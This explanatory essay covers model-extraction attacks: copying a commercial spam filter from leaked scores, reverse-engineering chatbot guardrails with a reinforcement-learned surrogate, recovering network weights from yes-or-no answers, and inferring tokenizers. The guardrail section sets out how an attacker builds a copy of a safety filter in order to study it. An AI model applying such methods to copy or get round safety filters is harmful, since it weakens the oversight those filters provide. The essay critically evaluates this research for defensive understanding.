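In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented a copy of Proofpoint's commercial spam classifier at DerbyCon, a hacking conference. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers collected messages and their scores, then trained the copy on them. They called the result a "copy-cat model" in a description reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

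The US standards agency NIST published an entry on the case, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on March 30. According to the entry, an attacker could use what the copy revealed to write emails that get better scores.

The scores made the copying easier. A score with a thousand distinguishable values can carry about 10 bits, compared with 1 for a hard label. A score also shows how far a message is from the threshold, so the outsider doesn't have to search for the boundary by trial and error.

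Proofpoint did not deny that a copy was possible. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) listed every version of the email product as affected, but rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The company argued that the copied engine, called MLX, was one part of a larger system. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The score the researchers had modeled was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also changed its spam rules every five minutes.

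Proofpoint's reply is convincing about the limits of this copy. A surrogate can reproduce one engine's score perfectly and still wrongly predict whether a message will arrive if a second engine also affects the decision. A surrogate trained once on old scores also goes out of date when the filter is updated frequently. The company offered no test to support its stronger claim that the newer engine was not susceptible to the technique at all. Neither NIST nor Proofpoint gave a figure for the copy's accuracy, even in reproducing the MLX score.

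Proofpoint's two mitigations aimed to stop the scores from leaking without changing the classifier. Outsiders could read the scores in the headers of messages that a customer's mail server returned because the recipient didn't exist. Proofpoint recommended checking that recipients existed before passing messages to that server. Customers could also stop adding the header that contained the scores, which the company said had no effect on how well the filter worked.

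### The Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack

Modern chatbots don't attach a spam score to their refusals, but Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they copied the guardrails of three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, for less than $85 in API fees. Their surrogate was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The main result is a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

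The attack is a version of the loop described above, with reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the way to fit the surrogate:

1. The surrogate writes replies to a batch of prompts. The prompts come from two public collections, one of jailbreaks and one of prompt injections.
2. The commercial system receives each prompt and reply, along with instructions for grading the reply from 0 to 6.
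3. The grade serves as the reward, and training shifts the surrogate toward replies that earn higher grades.
4. The prompts on which the surrogate and the commercial system differ most become the raw material for new ones. The surrogate combines or varies them, and the results join the pool for the next round.

The last step corresponds to asking about inputs that the imitator gets wrong. When Yao and colleagues compared the full method with two earlier extraction attacks, the full method usually produced the least toxic surrogate. It therefore improves on those attacks, but the result doesn't establish that it copied a guardrail.

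Their toxicity scores suggest the opposite. An automated judge rates how harmful each system's replies are, and lower scores are safer. On the jailbreak prompts, with Meta's LlamaGuard as the judge, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and its surrogate 0.201, eight times as high. DeepSeek scored 0.114 and its surrogate 0.277, while Qwen3 scored 0.054 and its surrogate 0.294. On the injection prompts the gaps were smaller, and with GPT-4o as the judge, the ChatGPT surrogate scored lower than ChatGPT (0.470 against 0.528).

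Measuring fidelity requires comparing the two filters' decisions prompt by prompt. Toxicity scores are averages, so even equal scores would not establish fidelity. Two filters that each stop 50 of 100 harmful prompts have the same average even if they never stop the same prompt. A surrogate that refused everything would get an excellent toxicity score but would be a very poor copy.

Yao and colleagues measured the rule matching rate by comparing answers on a multiple-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A choice between ethical positions is weak evidence of which requests a safety filter blocks. Widely shared values would also produce many matches between unrelated models. Without the untrained Llama's score on the same test, we can't tell how much of the 0.92 came from the attack.

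Yao and colleagues also tested whether the surrogates could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The ChatGPT surrogate was right on 90% of the jailbreak test set, with a recall of 85% and a precision of 94%. These figures measure how accurately the surrogate detects harmful prompts, rather than how closely it copies ChatGPT's filter. They also trained the surrogates on jailbreaks and tested them on injections, and the AUC was between 0.959 and 0.964 for all three commercial systems. The scores might have varied more if the surrogates had learned three different guardrails. The similarity may come from the Llama model and training prompts that all the surrogates shared.

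### Checking the learning-progress formula

For the claim that the surrogate caught up with the original, Yao and colleagues rely on a quantity they call learning progress. They print it as

learning progress = (T_victim − T_base) / (T_surrogate − T_base),

where T is a toxicity score and the victim is the commercial system. T_base is presumably the score of the untrained Llama, which they don't give. They report that for ChatGPT on the injection prompts, judged by GPT-4o, learning progress rose from 0.73 after 120 training iterations to 1.0 after 600.

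The printed formula gives values that fall toward 1 as the surrogate approaches the original, whereas the reported values rise toward 1. For example, suppose the untrained model's LlamaGuard score on the jailbreak prompts was 0.32, about the same as the worst surrogate in that comparison. At the start of training, the surrogate's score equals T_base, so the formula divides by zero. When the surrogate has improved to 0.30, the formula gives (0.025 − 0.32) / (0.30 − 0.32) = 14.75, and at its final score of 0.201, it gives about 2.5.

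Inverting the fraction fixes the direction, so that progress starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the two scores are equal. The formula is therefore probably a misprint. Under the same assumption about T_base, the corrected version gives 0.40 for the jailbreak prompts, meaning the surrogate covered 40% of the distance.

The reported 1.0 still doesn't match the toxicity scores. In either version, a value of 1 means that the surrogate and the victim have the same score, but the final scores for that dataset and judge are 0.470 and 0.528. Yao and colleagues may have capped the values at 1 or taken them from a different run. As printed, the formula and the scores don't support a claim of complete imitation.

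### Whose decisions the surrogate learned

A more basic problem than the arithmetic is that the surrogate learns from the filter and the model combined, because Yao and colleagues use "guardrail" for both a separate component and safety behavior inside the model. Zhang and colleagues found that a filter may produce few or none of a system's refusals, so the surrogate could mostly copy the model's own safety training. An attacker would first have to use Hackett and Garraghan's method to separate the filter's refusals from the model's.

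The reward makes this worse because it is the commercial model's grade of a reply, not a decision to block or allow anything. The commercial model grades replies using a scoring guide that Yao and colleagues wrote. For harmful prompts, the guide awards points for refusing, whatever the system's own filter would have done. Up to half of the grade depends on how closely the reply resembles the one the commercial model would have given, so the surrogate can still learn some of the original's behavior. But it could also become safer simply by learning the guide.

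A cleaner experiment would put a known filter in front of a model and log every block. Researchers would train the surrogate only on what an outsider can see, then use the log to measure how often it predicts the filter's own decisions on new prompts, including borderline ones. They would run the same test on the untrained surrogate for comparison. Until someone does this for a commercial chatbot, the $85 is best read as the cost of training a somewhat safer Llama with a commercial model as the grader.

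### What a copy reveals about the original's internals

Yao and colleagues chose their surrogate's architecture before sending the first query, and used the same one for all three systems. Its number of layers and its tokenizer come from Llama, so they don't show how the copied systems were built. In general, a surrogate's design doesn't reveal the original's. Sethi and colleagues note that a linear surrogate can be useful even when the original's boundary is curved, so a surrogate that works well is weak evidence about what kind of classifier it imitates.

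Weights are even harder to recover, because many sets of weights produce identical behavior. Jagielski and colleagues explain this for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 contributes 3 × ReLU(2x). If the weights are 20 and 0.3, it contributes 0.3 × ReLU(20x), which is the same for every x. The order of neurons within a layer is also arbitrary, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders. A network can even contain neurons that never affect the output, so matching its output on every input wouldn't reveal how many neurons it has.

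For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence, meaning identical answers on all inputs, as the most that input-output behavior can establish. Methods that solve for a network's weights recover them only up to changes that leave those answers the same. Very simple models are an exception. Tramèr and colleagues show that if an outsider knows a classifier is a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of d features, and it returns exact confidence values, d + 1 queries are typically enough to calculate all its weights.

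Functional equivalence is nearly impossible to confirm by testing. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can give a nonzero output on as few as one in p^k inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k grows with the network's width. With 256 values per feature and k = 3, that is one input in 16.8 million. A filter with a special rule for one rare phrase could behave similarly, and a surrogate might lack that rule yet still have excellent measured fidelity.

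A surrogate can still suggest what the original filter responds to. The outsider can inspect the surrogate and see, for instance, that certain words raise its spam score. This finding doesn't explain the original where the two filters disagree, a limit that *AtomEx* also acknowledges for its own explanations. The outsider can test whether the words affect the original by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in those words.

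## Recovering exact weights from yes-or-no answers

A surrogate copies a filter's decisions but has its own weights. For some kinds of network, an outsider can use the same decisions to calculate the original's weights, except for differences that never affect an answer. Cryptographers developed most of these methods. To them, a neural network resembles a block cipher, because both alternate secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear steps, and an attacker can choose inputs that expose the secret part.

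### A filter with two inputs

Suppose a filter reads two numbers, x1 and x2, and blocks the input when 2x1 + x2 − 4 is above 0. The outsider knows that the rule has the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0, but doesn't know the weights w1 and w2 (2 and 1) or the constant term b (−4), called the bias.

With x2 fixed at 0, the filter allows x1 = 0 and blocks x1 = 8. The outsider uses bisection, the halving method from the capital-letters example, to find where the decision flips. After 13 queries, the range around x1 = 2 has shrunk from 8 to 8/2^13, just under 0.001. The same search along x2, with x1 fixed at 0, finds a flip at x2 = 4.

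At a flip the weighted sum is zero, which gives two equations:

2·w1 + b = 0 and 4·w2 + b = 0.

So w1 = −b/2 and w2 = −b/4. If b is −4, the weights are 2 and 1. If b is −8, they are 4 and 2, but any given input gets the same decision from both filters. A positive b would reverse the decisions, so the outsider can rule it out, but no number of queries can determine the common scale of b and the weights.

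Recovering a filter with d inputs takes about 13d queries at this precision, and each additional decimal digit takes three or four more queries per input. Tramèr and colleagues needed only d + 1 queries when the classifier returned exact confidence values. For a 32 by 32 pixel color photograph, with 3,072 input values, the difference is about 40,000 queries instead of 3,073. In this case, hiding the confidence values increases the number of queries needed but doesn't prevent recovery.

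The outsider can also compare the weights using only inputs near a single flip. Starting from the flip at (2, 0), they raise x1 by 0.1 and search along x2 for the new flip, which is at x2 = −0.2. Lowering x2 by 0.2 offsets raising x1 by 0.1, so w1 is twice w2. This works even if the boundary is flat only near that point, as is often the case for a neural network.

### What the bends in a boundary reveal

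A ReLU network follows a single linear formula, and its decision boundary is flat, as long as no neuron switches between passing on its weighted sum and outputting zero. When a neuron switches, the formula changes and the boundary bends. At each bend, some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, which gives an outsider an equation for that neuron's weights even though the service returns only labels.

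Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, built an attack on this. The outsider collects bends as follows:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary, then find a second boundary point close to it.
2. Walk in a straight line through the two points until the boundary veers away from the line. That is a bend.
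3. On each side of the bend, measure the tilt of the flat piece with the local version of bisection, one input coordinate at a time.
4. Calculate where the two flat pieces intersect, which gives the full extent of the bend nearby.

With three inputs, the flat pieces are parts of planes and the bend is a straight line. The inputs at which the neuron switches also form a plane, which contains the bend. Many planes contain that line, but only one also contains a second bend of the same neuron running in another direction. Suppose the two bends have directions (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Only (1, 2, 2) and its multiples are perpendicular to both, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2. If one of the bends passes through (1, 1, 1), the weighted inputs and the bias must sum to zero there, so the bias on the same scale is −5. Cryptographers call a neuron's weight vector with unknown scale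 and sign its signature.

The outsider doesn't know which bends belong to the same neuron, but can group them by comparing them in pairs. Two random lines in space almost never lie in a common plane, so two bends that do probably belong to the same neuron.

The next layer can compensate for a positive scale factor, but the sign matters because reversing all the signs in ReLU(x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 5) makes it active on the opposite side of the plane. To find the active side, Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measure the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. This distance tends to be shorter on the active side, where the neuron's output changes and pushes later neurons toward their switching points. The effect is modest; in their test network, later neurons changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side.

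A single comparison often gives the wrong answer, so the attack repeats it at many bends and takes a majority vote. If each vote is right with probability 0.5 + δ, then

N = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

votes are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority below α. With votes that are right 55% of the time and an α of 1%, N is 921. With votes that are right 65% of the time, it is only 102.

The switching surface of a second-layer neuron is flat in the space of first-layer outputs, but in the input space it changes direction wherever a first-layer neuron switches. Once outsiders have the first layer's weights, they can therefore calculate that layer's outputs at each of the remaining bends and repeat the procedure on those outputs, then do the same for each later layer. At any given bend, however, ReLU has set many of those outputs to zero, and the bend gives no information about the weights attached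 to them. Recovering deeper layers therefore takes more bends, sometimes millions.

### From a polynomial-time algorithm to a working attack

The computer scientist Eric Baum posed the label-only problem in 1991. The first attack to use the cryptographers' approach, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), handled networks with at most four hidden neurons. It found the signs by trying every combination, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations, too many for any computer to try.

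Carlini and colleagues determine each sign separately by vote, so the work no longer doubles with every added neuron. They describe the whole attack as polynomial, meaning that the number of queries and the computing time grow like a fixed power of the network's size. They tested it on a network that classified small photographs and had 832 neurons in four hidden layers, with 935,370 weights and biases in total. They recovered every sign correctly and usually recovered the weights to 18 or more bits of precision.

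This was a test of the separate steps rather than a black-box attack. To save time, Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own weights instead of measuring it with queries. They also skipped the slow grouping of bends and assumed at each layer that the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that the original method would need about 94 years to group 100,000 bends for the first layer of that network. Their replacement calculates an approximate weight vector from each bend and checks whether two such vectors point the same way. They used it to recover the layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, but still relied on access to the network's internals to find the bends.

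#### Neurons that almost never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenges the polynomial claim. The attack needs bends from every neuron, and a neuron that is active on nearly all inputs rarely produces one. If a neuron is active on a share p of random inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). In the paper's experiments, the number of bends found for a neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. The probability is 0.5 for a neuron active on half of inputs and about 0.000002 for one inactive on only one input in a million, so the outsider would find the second neuron's bends about 250,000 times less often.

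Such neurons occur in ordinarily trained networks. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then looked for the neuron in each layer that switched least often. Its chance of switching fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to observe a switch rose exponentially.

An attack can leave out neurons that are always inactive because they contribute nothing. If it leaves out a neuron that is always active, it gets the next layer's weights slightly wrong, because that neuron feeds the layer on every input. Using more bends reduced this error only up to a point. Ito and colleagues' remedy relies on ReLU having no effect on an always-active neuron. If the neuron computes 2x + 5 and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, the combined contribution is 6x + 15. The outsider can work out this combined term from the next layer's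 bends without separating the 3 from the 2x + 5. The copy doesn't contain the neuron's exact weights, but it behaves like the original unless the neuron switches off.

#### Trained networks, from labels alone

A year later, the same three researchers carried out every step on trained networks with nothing but labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) replaced the walking test for signs with one that needs no additional queries. It uses the tilts on the two sides of each bend, which the outsider has already measured. Let v be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and let w be the neuron's weight vector translated back to the input. Then, with suitable scaling,

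v(active side) = v(inactive side) + β·w,

where β differs from bend to bend and can be positive or negative. Because of the extra term, the angle between v and the signature varies more on the active side. In practice the test also has to correct for distortions from earlier layers and for neurons whose weights point in similar directions.

On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron, the new test got 506 of 510 signs right and the walking test got 337. A further check corrected the new test's four errors. This comparison assumed exact knowledge of the earlier layers. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports another sign test that uses the boundary's tilt and also avoids trying every combination.

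The complete attack targeted smaller networks, with 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. False groupings were a particular problem in the deeper layers, because bends from a later neuron can fit together as if they belonged to the layer under attack. To catch these, the attack calculates a new point where the supposed switching plane should cross the boundary and checks whether the boundary bends there.

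Ito and colleagues recovered every hidden neuron except those active on 1% or less of random inputs. Their copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs made of random numbers. Agreement could be lower on pictures of handwritten digits, because a neuron that is rarely active on random numbers might often be active on those pictures.

High agreement alone would not prove that the weights were right. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial weight recovery with ordinary surrogate training. When they recovered the signs without access to the original's weights, more of the signs were wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the original. Ito and colleagues also compared the weights directly. After they scaled each weight vector to length 1, every recovered hidden-layer vector was within 0.00001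 of the true one.

### The number of queries

The recoveries that used only labels took the following numbers of queries:

| Attack | What it recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Signatures in layer 1 of a network 64 neurons wide | 21 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Signatures in layer 2 of the same network | 1.8 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | 26 of the 64 signatures in its layer 3 | 4.9 billion |
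| Chen and colleagues | Both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | A network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | A network with six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion |

The six-layer network has only 14,090 weights and biases, but extracting them takes 106 billion queries, or more than three years at a thousand queries per second. By the counting argument, that many yes-or-no answers is nearly the minimum for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each. For 14,090 numbers, even at 64 bits each, about 270,000 queries would in principle be enough if each returned one of ten labels. The attack used almost 400,000 times as many.

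Collecting bends took nearly all of these queries, at about 265,000 per bend. Each bend requires two tilts, and each tilt has 784 coordinates, which works out to about 170 queries per coordinate. Ito and colleagues used 20,000 bends for the four-layer networks and 400,000 for the six-layer ones, so adding two layers of 16 neurons increased the number of queries twentyfold.

Extraction takes far fewer queries when the service returns its scores. An earlier attack that could read the network's raw scores took 164 million queries on the same LeNet-5 layers, about a thirteenth of what Chen and colleagues needed with labels.

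### Recovering a convolutional architecture

Most of these attacks assume that the outsider knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. That assumption matters less for a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, because other methods can already recover the layer sizes. A convolutional network has a more complicated design. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across a picture, and often then applies pooling, which merges neighboring results into one.

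*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed that one can read this design directly from the weight vectors recovered from the bends. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a neuron in a fully connected layer would have weights for all 784 pixels. If a recovered vector is zero outside a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer is convolutional with a 5 by 5 kernel. If the patches of neighboring neurons start at columns 0, 2 and 4, the kernel moves two pixels at a time.

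A layer usually applies several kernels to each patch, so the number of distinct weight patterns on one patch gives the number of kernels. Patterns cut off at the edge of the picture show whether the network pads its pictures with zeros. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighboring results, also causes bends when two results tie for the largest. The vector recovered from such a bend is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, and it shows which results the network pools together.

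Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture exactly for every network they tested, from labels as well as from raw scores, with only a few additional queries. Their method derives the architecture from weights that the attack has already partly recovered, which reverses the usual order. To use it, an outsider must be able to make enough queries to find the bends and must already know that the network belongs to this general family.

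### Applying the attacks to real filters

The ten-label networks in these experiments are easier targets than a filter that only blocks or allows. A label from ten classes carries up to 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. Ten classes can also have up to 45 pairwise boundaries, which gives the outsider more surfaces to search for bends than the single boundary between two classes.

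Carlini and colleagues designed their attack for any number of classes, but one step, finding the signs of the last hidden layer, appears to need more than two. That layer has no later neurons whose switching could reveal its signs, so they instead measure the distance to the point where the boundary meets that of a third class, which a yes-or-no filter doesn't have. Ito and colleagues' newer sign test uses only the tilts, so it should avoid this problem, but they tested it on ten classes. Of the label-only attacks above, only the 2024 one with up to four neurons was designed for two labels.

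#### Inputs that can't change gradually

All of these attacks assume that the outsider can submit any list of real numbers, which text doesn't allow. Suppose the two-input filter 2x1 + x2 − 4 is an old spam filter, where x1 and x2 count how often two suspicious words occur in a message. The outsider can learn that it allows two of the first word but blocks three, and allows four of the second but blocks five. The rule 5x1 + 3x2 − 12 makes the same decision on every possible pair of counts. Even with unlimited queries, the outsider could not tell whether the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 or 5 : 3.

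A filter based on a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. The outsider can choose tokens but can't submit a point halfway between the lists for "cake" and "knife". Bisection, walking along the boundary and measuring its tilt all require small steps through such points.

Image filters come closer to meeting the assumption, but ordinary picture files don't fully meet it. A pixel typically has 256 brightness levels per color, so bisection along one pixel ends after eight queries. The attacks in the table used inputs with arbitrary fractions and negative values, which an attacker couldn't send to a service that accepts only uploaded pictures.

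#### Arithmetic that is too coarse

The attacks also assume precise arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that they typically rely on 64-bit numbers and small or simple ReLU networks, and don't apply to its larger convolutional models, which use 16 bits. In the most common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Bisection with such numbers would stop at roughly the precision of the two-input example, but the attacks use far smaller steps to measure tilts. Errors in one layer also carry over into the next.

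Small variations between runs would cause similar trouble. If a filter sometimes gives different answers to the same input near its boundary, bisection may continue into the wrong half of the range. Repeating each query and taking the majority answer would help, but it would multiply the number of queries, which is already in the billions.

#### Transformers

Many recent filters are transformers, the design behind today's language models, and transformers lack the piecewise linear structure that the attacks exploit. They usually have smooth activation functions, so their boundaries curve where a ReLU network's would bend sharply. Their attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens, also multiply input-dependent quantities together, so the network would not be piecewise linear even without activation functions.

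Researchers have overcome some of these obstacles, but with much more access to the model. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses the curvature of one part of a transformer to recover the directions of that part's weight vectors. The attacker must feed chosen numbers directly into that part and read its raw output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) targets a complete block, one of the repeated units in a transformer, and each query returns the block's full output vector for the last token. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a setting it describes as "somewhat simplified", and reports no immediate implications for deployed systems.

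An outsider who sees only "block" or "allow" from a text filter can't choose the numbers that enter a block of the network or see the numbers that leave it. Size is another obstacle, since a filter built on an 8-billion-parameter language model has more than 500,000 times as many weights as the six-layer network that took 106 billion queries.

Label-only extraction is therefore a more realistic threat to a small ReLU classifier that accepts precise numbers through an API, such as one that scores financial transactions. Even then, the outsider would need permission to send billions of queries.

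### Filters that read the main model's activations

A filter can also work from the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads a text. The simplest such filter is a linear probe. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the probe blocks the input when

w·h(x) > t,

where w is a list of weights, t is a threshold, and the dot means that the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The refusal direction that Xu and Sheng compared across models could serve as w. The probe's decisions depend on the main model's internals, so it is natural to worry that they also expose the main model.

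Decisions alone can't determine h. Let A be any invertible matrix, which mixes the entries of a list in a way that another matrix can undo. Replace the activations h by Ah, and the probe's weights w by A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse. The probe's score is then

(A^(−T)w)·(Ah) = w·(A^(−1)Ah) = w·h.

Changing the activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves the score, and therefore the decision, unchanged for each input. For example, if w = (2, 1) and the activations change from (h1, h2) to (h1 + h2, h2), the matching weights are (2, −1). The score is still 2(h1 + h2) − h2 = 2h1 + h2. If the original activations are (1, 3), both versions give a score of 5.

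The score also depends on only one direction in h. The activations (1, 3) and (2, 1) both give 5, so the probe can't distinguish them. If h has 4,096 entries, the activations could change in the other 4,095 directions without affecting any decision. If the probe reads only the prompt, the layers after it don't affect the decision either, so nothing about their weights can leak this way.

This argument applies to an outsider who knows nothing about how the model computes h. Knowing the architecture rules out many choices of A. For example, if h comes from a ReLU layer, a single ReLU neuron generally couldn't compute h1 + h2, because that sum changes slope at the switching points of two neurons. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors would still be possible, but most other mixing would not. If such a model also accepted arbitrary real numbers, an outsider could treat the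 probe as its output layer and use the bends in the probe's boundary to recover the layers below. A probe on a small image network could thus expose part of that network. Discrete text, coarse arithmetic and smooth activation functions would still make this difficult for a language model. Transformers also allow more choices of A, because neighboring weight matrices can compensate for many kinds of mixing.

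If a probe runs on a public model, anyone can download the model and calculate h(x) for any text, so only w and t are unknown. The outsider can estimate them as when training a surrogate, by sending texts whose activations lie close to the estimated boundary. Recovering 4,096 weights of 16 bits each exactly would take at least 65,536 yes-or-no answers, though a useful approximation might take far fewer.

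If the outsider doesn't know which public model is running, the probe's decisions might help identify it. The outsider could train a probe on each candidate model's activations and see which probe best predicts the service's decisions. But each probe would learn its own w, and a probe trained on the wrong model could fit well enough to make nearly the same decisions. The service's false alarms would probably be the most useful test cases, as they are for AP-Test.

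## What input preparation and output blocking reveal about the model

The weight-recovery attacks fail on text partly because a service splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. That step also leaks information, as do the code that resizes images and the filters that block certain outputs. Text beyond the context window and pixels that the service crops away can't influence the answer, and a sentence that the filter blocks can't appear in a reply. An outsider can use these limits to rule out guesses. Debenedetti and colleagues compare their attacks of this kind to impossible differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that discards any guess about a cipher's internal state that would lead to an output the cipher can't produce.

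### Byte-pair encoding

Developers build most tokenizers with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a large sample of text and a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes (an English letter takes one byte). It finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in the sample, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

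Suppose the whole sample is "banana band". The pair "a" and "n" occurs three times, more than any other, so "an" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is now "b" and "an", which occurs twice, so the next token is "ban". After these two merges the tokenizer splits "band" into "ban" and "d".

Every token longer than one byte is therefore two shorter tokens joined together. An outsider who knows the short tokens can find the longer ones by trying combinations, if they can tell whether a string is one token or two.

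### The truncation test

Debenedetti and colleagues used the context window to tell. The outsider writes "My favorite color is red", then many copies of the string, then "My favorite color is". The model answers "red" if everything fits into the window, but if the padding is too long, the service cuts off the opening sentence that states the color.

In a window of 1,000 tokens, 750 copies of "band" used as padding take up 750 tokens if the word is a single token, leaving 250 for the two sentences. If the word is two tokens, the padding takes up 1,500 and pushes the fact out. Fewer than 500 copies would fit either way, and 1,000 would leave no room for the fact in either case.

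A model may answer "red" even without access to the fact, so the test would be safer with a fact that is harder to guess. Running the copies together can also mislead. If "ba" is a token and "ab" isn't, 750 copies of "ab" can still come to only 751 tokens, because the tokenizer can split them into "a", 749 copies of "ba", and "b". With a line break after each copy, each would take two tokens if "ab" is a token and three if it isn't, so 400 copies would take 800 or 1,200 tokens.

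Debenedetti and colleagues started from single bytes and recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary in 819,869,857 queries, which would take nine and a half days at a thousand queries per second. Short tokens took far fewer queries to find than long ones. The first 5 million queries found almost 14,000 tokens of two to four bytes, while more than half of all queries went to finding tokens longer than ten bytes, of which they list only about 4,200.

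An outsider rarely needs the whole vocabulary. To learn how the tokenizer splits a particular text, they only have to test combinations that occur in it. For "hello", they would test "he" and "el" but not "ho". On text from Wikipedia, this took about 30,000 queries per megabyte, and fewer per megabyte as the text got longer.

The same trick can measure the context window. The outsider varies the length of the padding to find the point at which the fact disappears. Bisection finds a window of up to a million tokens in about 20 queries. The service rather than the model may set this limit. The blogger anyech found that Alibaba's cloud platform accepted at most 73,728 input tokens for the language model GLM-5, whose own window is 202,752 tokens.

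### What a tokenizer gives away

Some tokens are clues to the text the tokenizer was trained on. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", the names of two Reddit users. Strings this long become tokens only if they occur very often in the training text, so that text must have contained a lot of Reddit. A tokenizer trained on medical records could reveal more sensitive information.

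The order of the merges reveals more, because the algorithm always picks the pair that is most frequent at that point. Someone with the ordered list can estimate how much of the sample was code and how much was in each language. A list of tokens doesn't include the order, but token counts sometimes reveal it. Suppose "ab", "bc" and "cd" are tokens, but "abc", "bcd" and "abcd" are not. If the algorithm learned "bc" first, the tokenizer splits "abcd" into three tokens ("a", "bc", "d"). Otherwise it splits the string into two ("ab", "cd").

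All this describes the tokenizer's sample, which may differ from the model's training data. A string can be common enough in the sample to become a token but hardly occur in the training data, so the model never learns what to do with it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) give this mismatch as the cause of the odd behavior that "SolidGoldMagikarp" triggers in some models.

A tokenizer also narrows down the model's family, but it is poor evidence of which member is running, since developers tend to reuse one tokenizer across several models. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, GPT-4's tokenizer has 100,277 tokens, while GPT-5 and the earlier o1 share one with 200,019. The vocabulary size is part of the architecture, because a language model computes one score for each token. The tokenizer doesn't reveal the number of layers or the weights, and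 a rival could train a different model with the same tokenizer.

### Longer windows and official token counts

The truncation test suited GPT-2, whose window holds about a thousand tokens. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens, according to *Context windows* in Anthropic's API documentation. On those models, each query would need at least 750,000 tokens of padding. If input were priced at a dollar per million tokens, extracting a vocabulary like GPT-2's would cost about $615 million, and finding the splits for a megabyte of chosen text $22,500.

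A long window also makes the model's answer a less reliable signal. Anthropic warns that recall gets worse as the number of tokens grows, so a model may fail to answer "red" even when the fact is still in the window. A model may also answer "red" after the original message has left the window, if the service summarizes older parts of the conversation and the summary includes the fact.

Claude's API no longer drops excess text silently either. It now returns an error when an input exceeds the context window, a change that an earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* dates to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The original test no longer works, but a simpler one is possible because the error shows that the padding was too long without relying on the model's recall. Chat apps may still discard the oldest text first.

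An outsider has little reason to do any of this when the service reports the number of tokens. Services have a good commercial reason to report it, because customers pay by the token and need to know what will fit. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a free endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that returns the number of tokens in an input. Customers on the highest tier can call it 20,000 times a minute. At that rate, 30,000 queries take a minute and a half, and the number needed for GPT-2's full vocabulary would take about four weeks.

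Comparing token counts also shows when a tokenizer changes. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) presents a tool that sends the same text to several Claude models, and concludes that Opus 4.7 was the first to use a new tokenizer. Anthropic had announced this change. Parikh used similar evidence against the mislabeled Llama 4 Maverick endpoint.

### Published and reconstructed tokenizers

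Some developers publish their tokenizers. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) demonstrates a web app that shows how GPT-2's tokenizer splits text as the user types. To tell which of several public tokenizers a model uses, an outsider needs only a few strings that those tokenizers split into different numbers of tokens.

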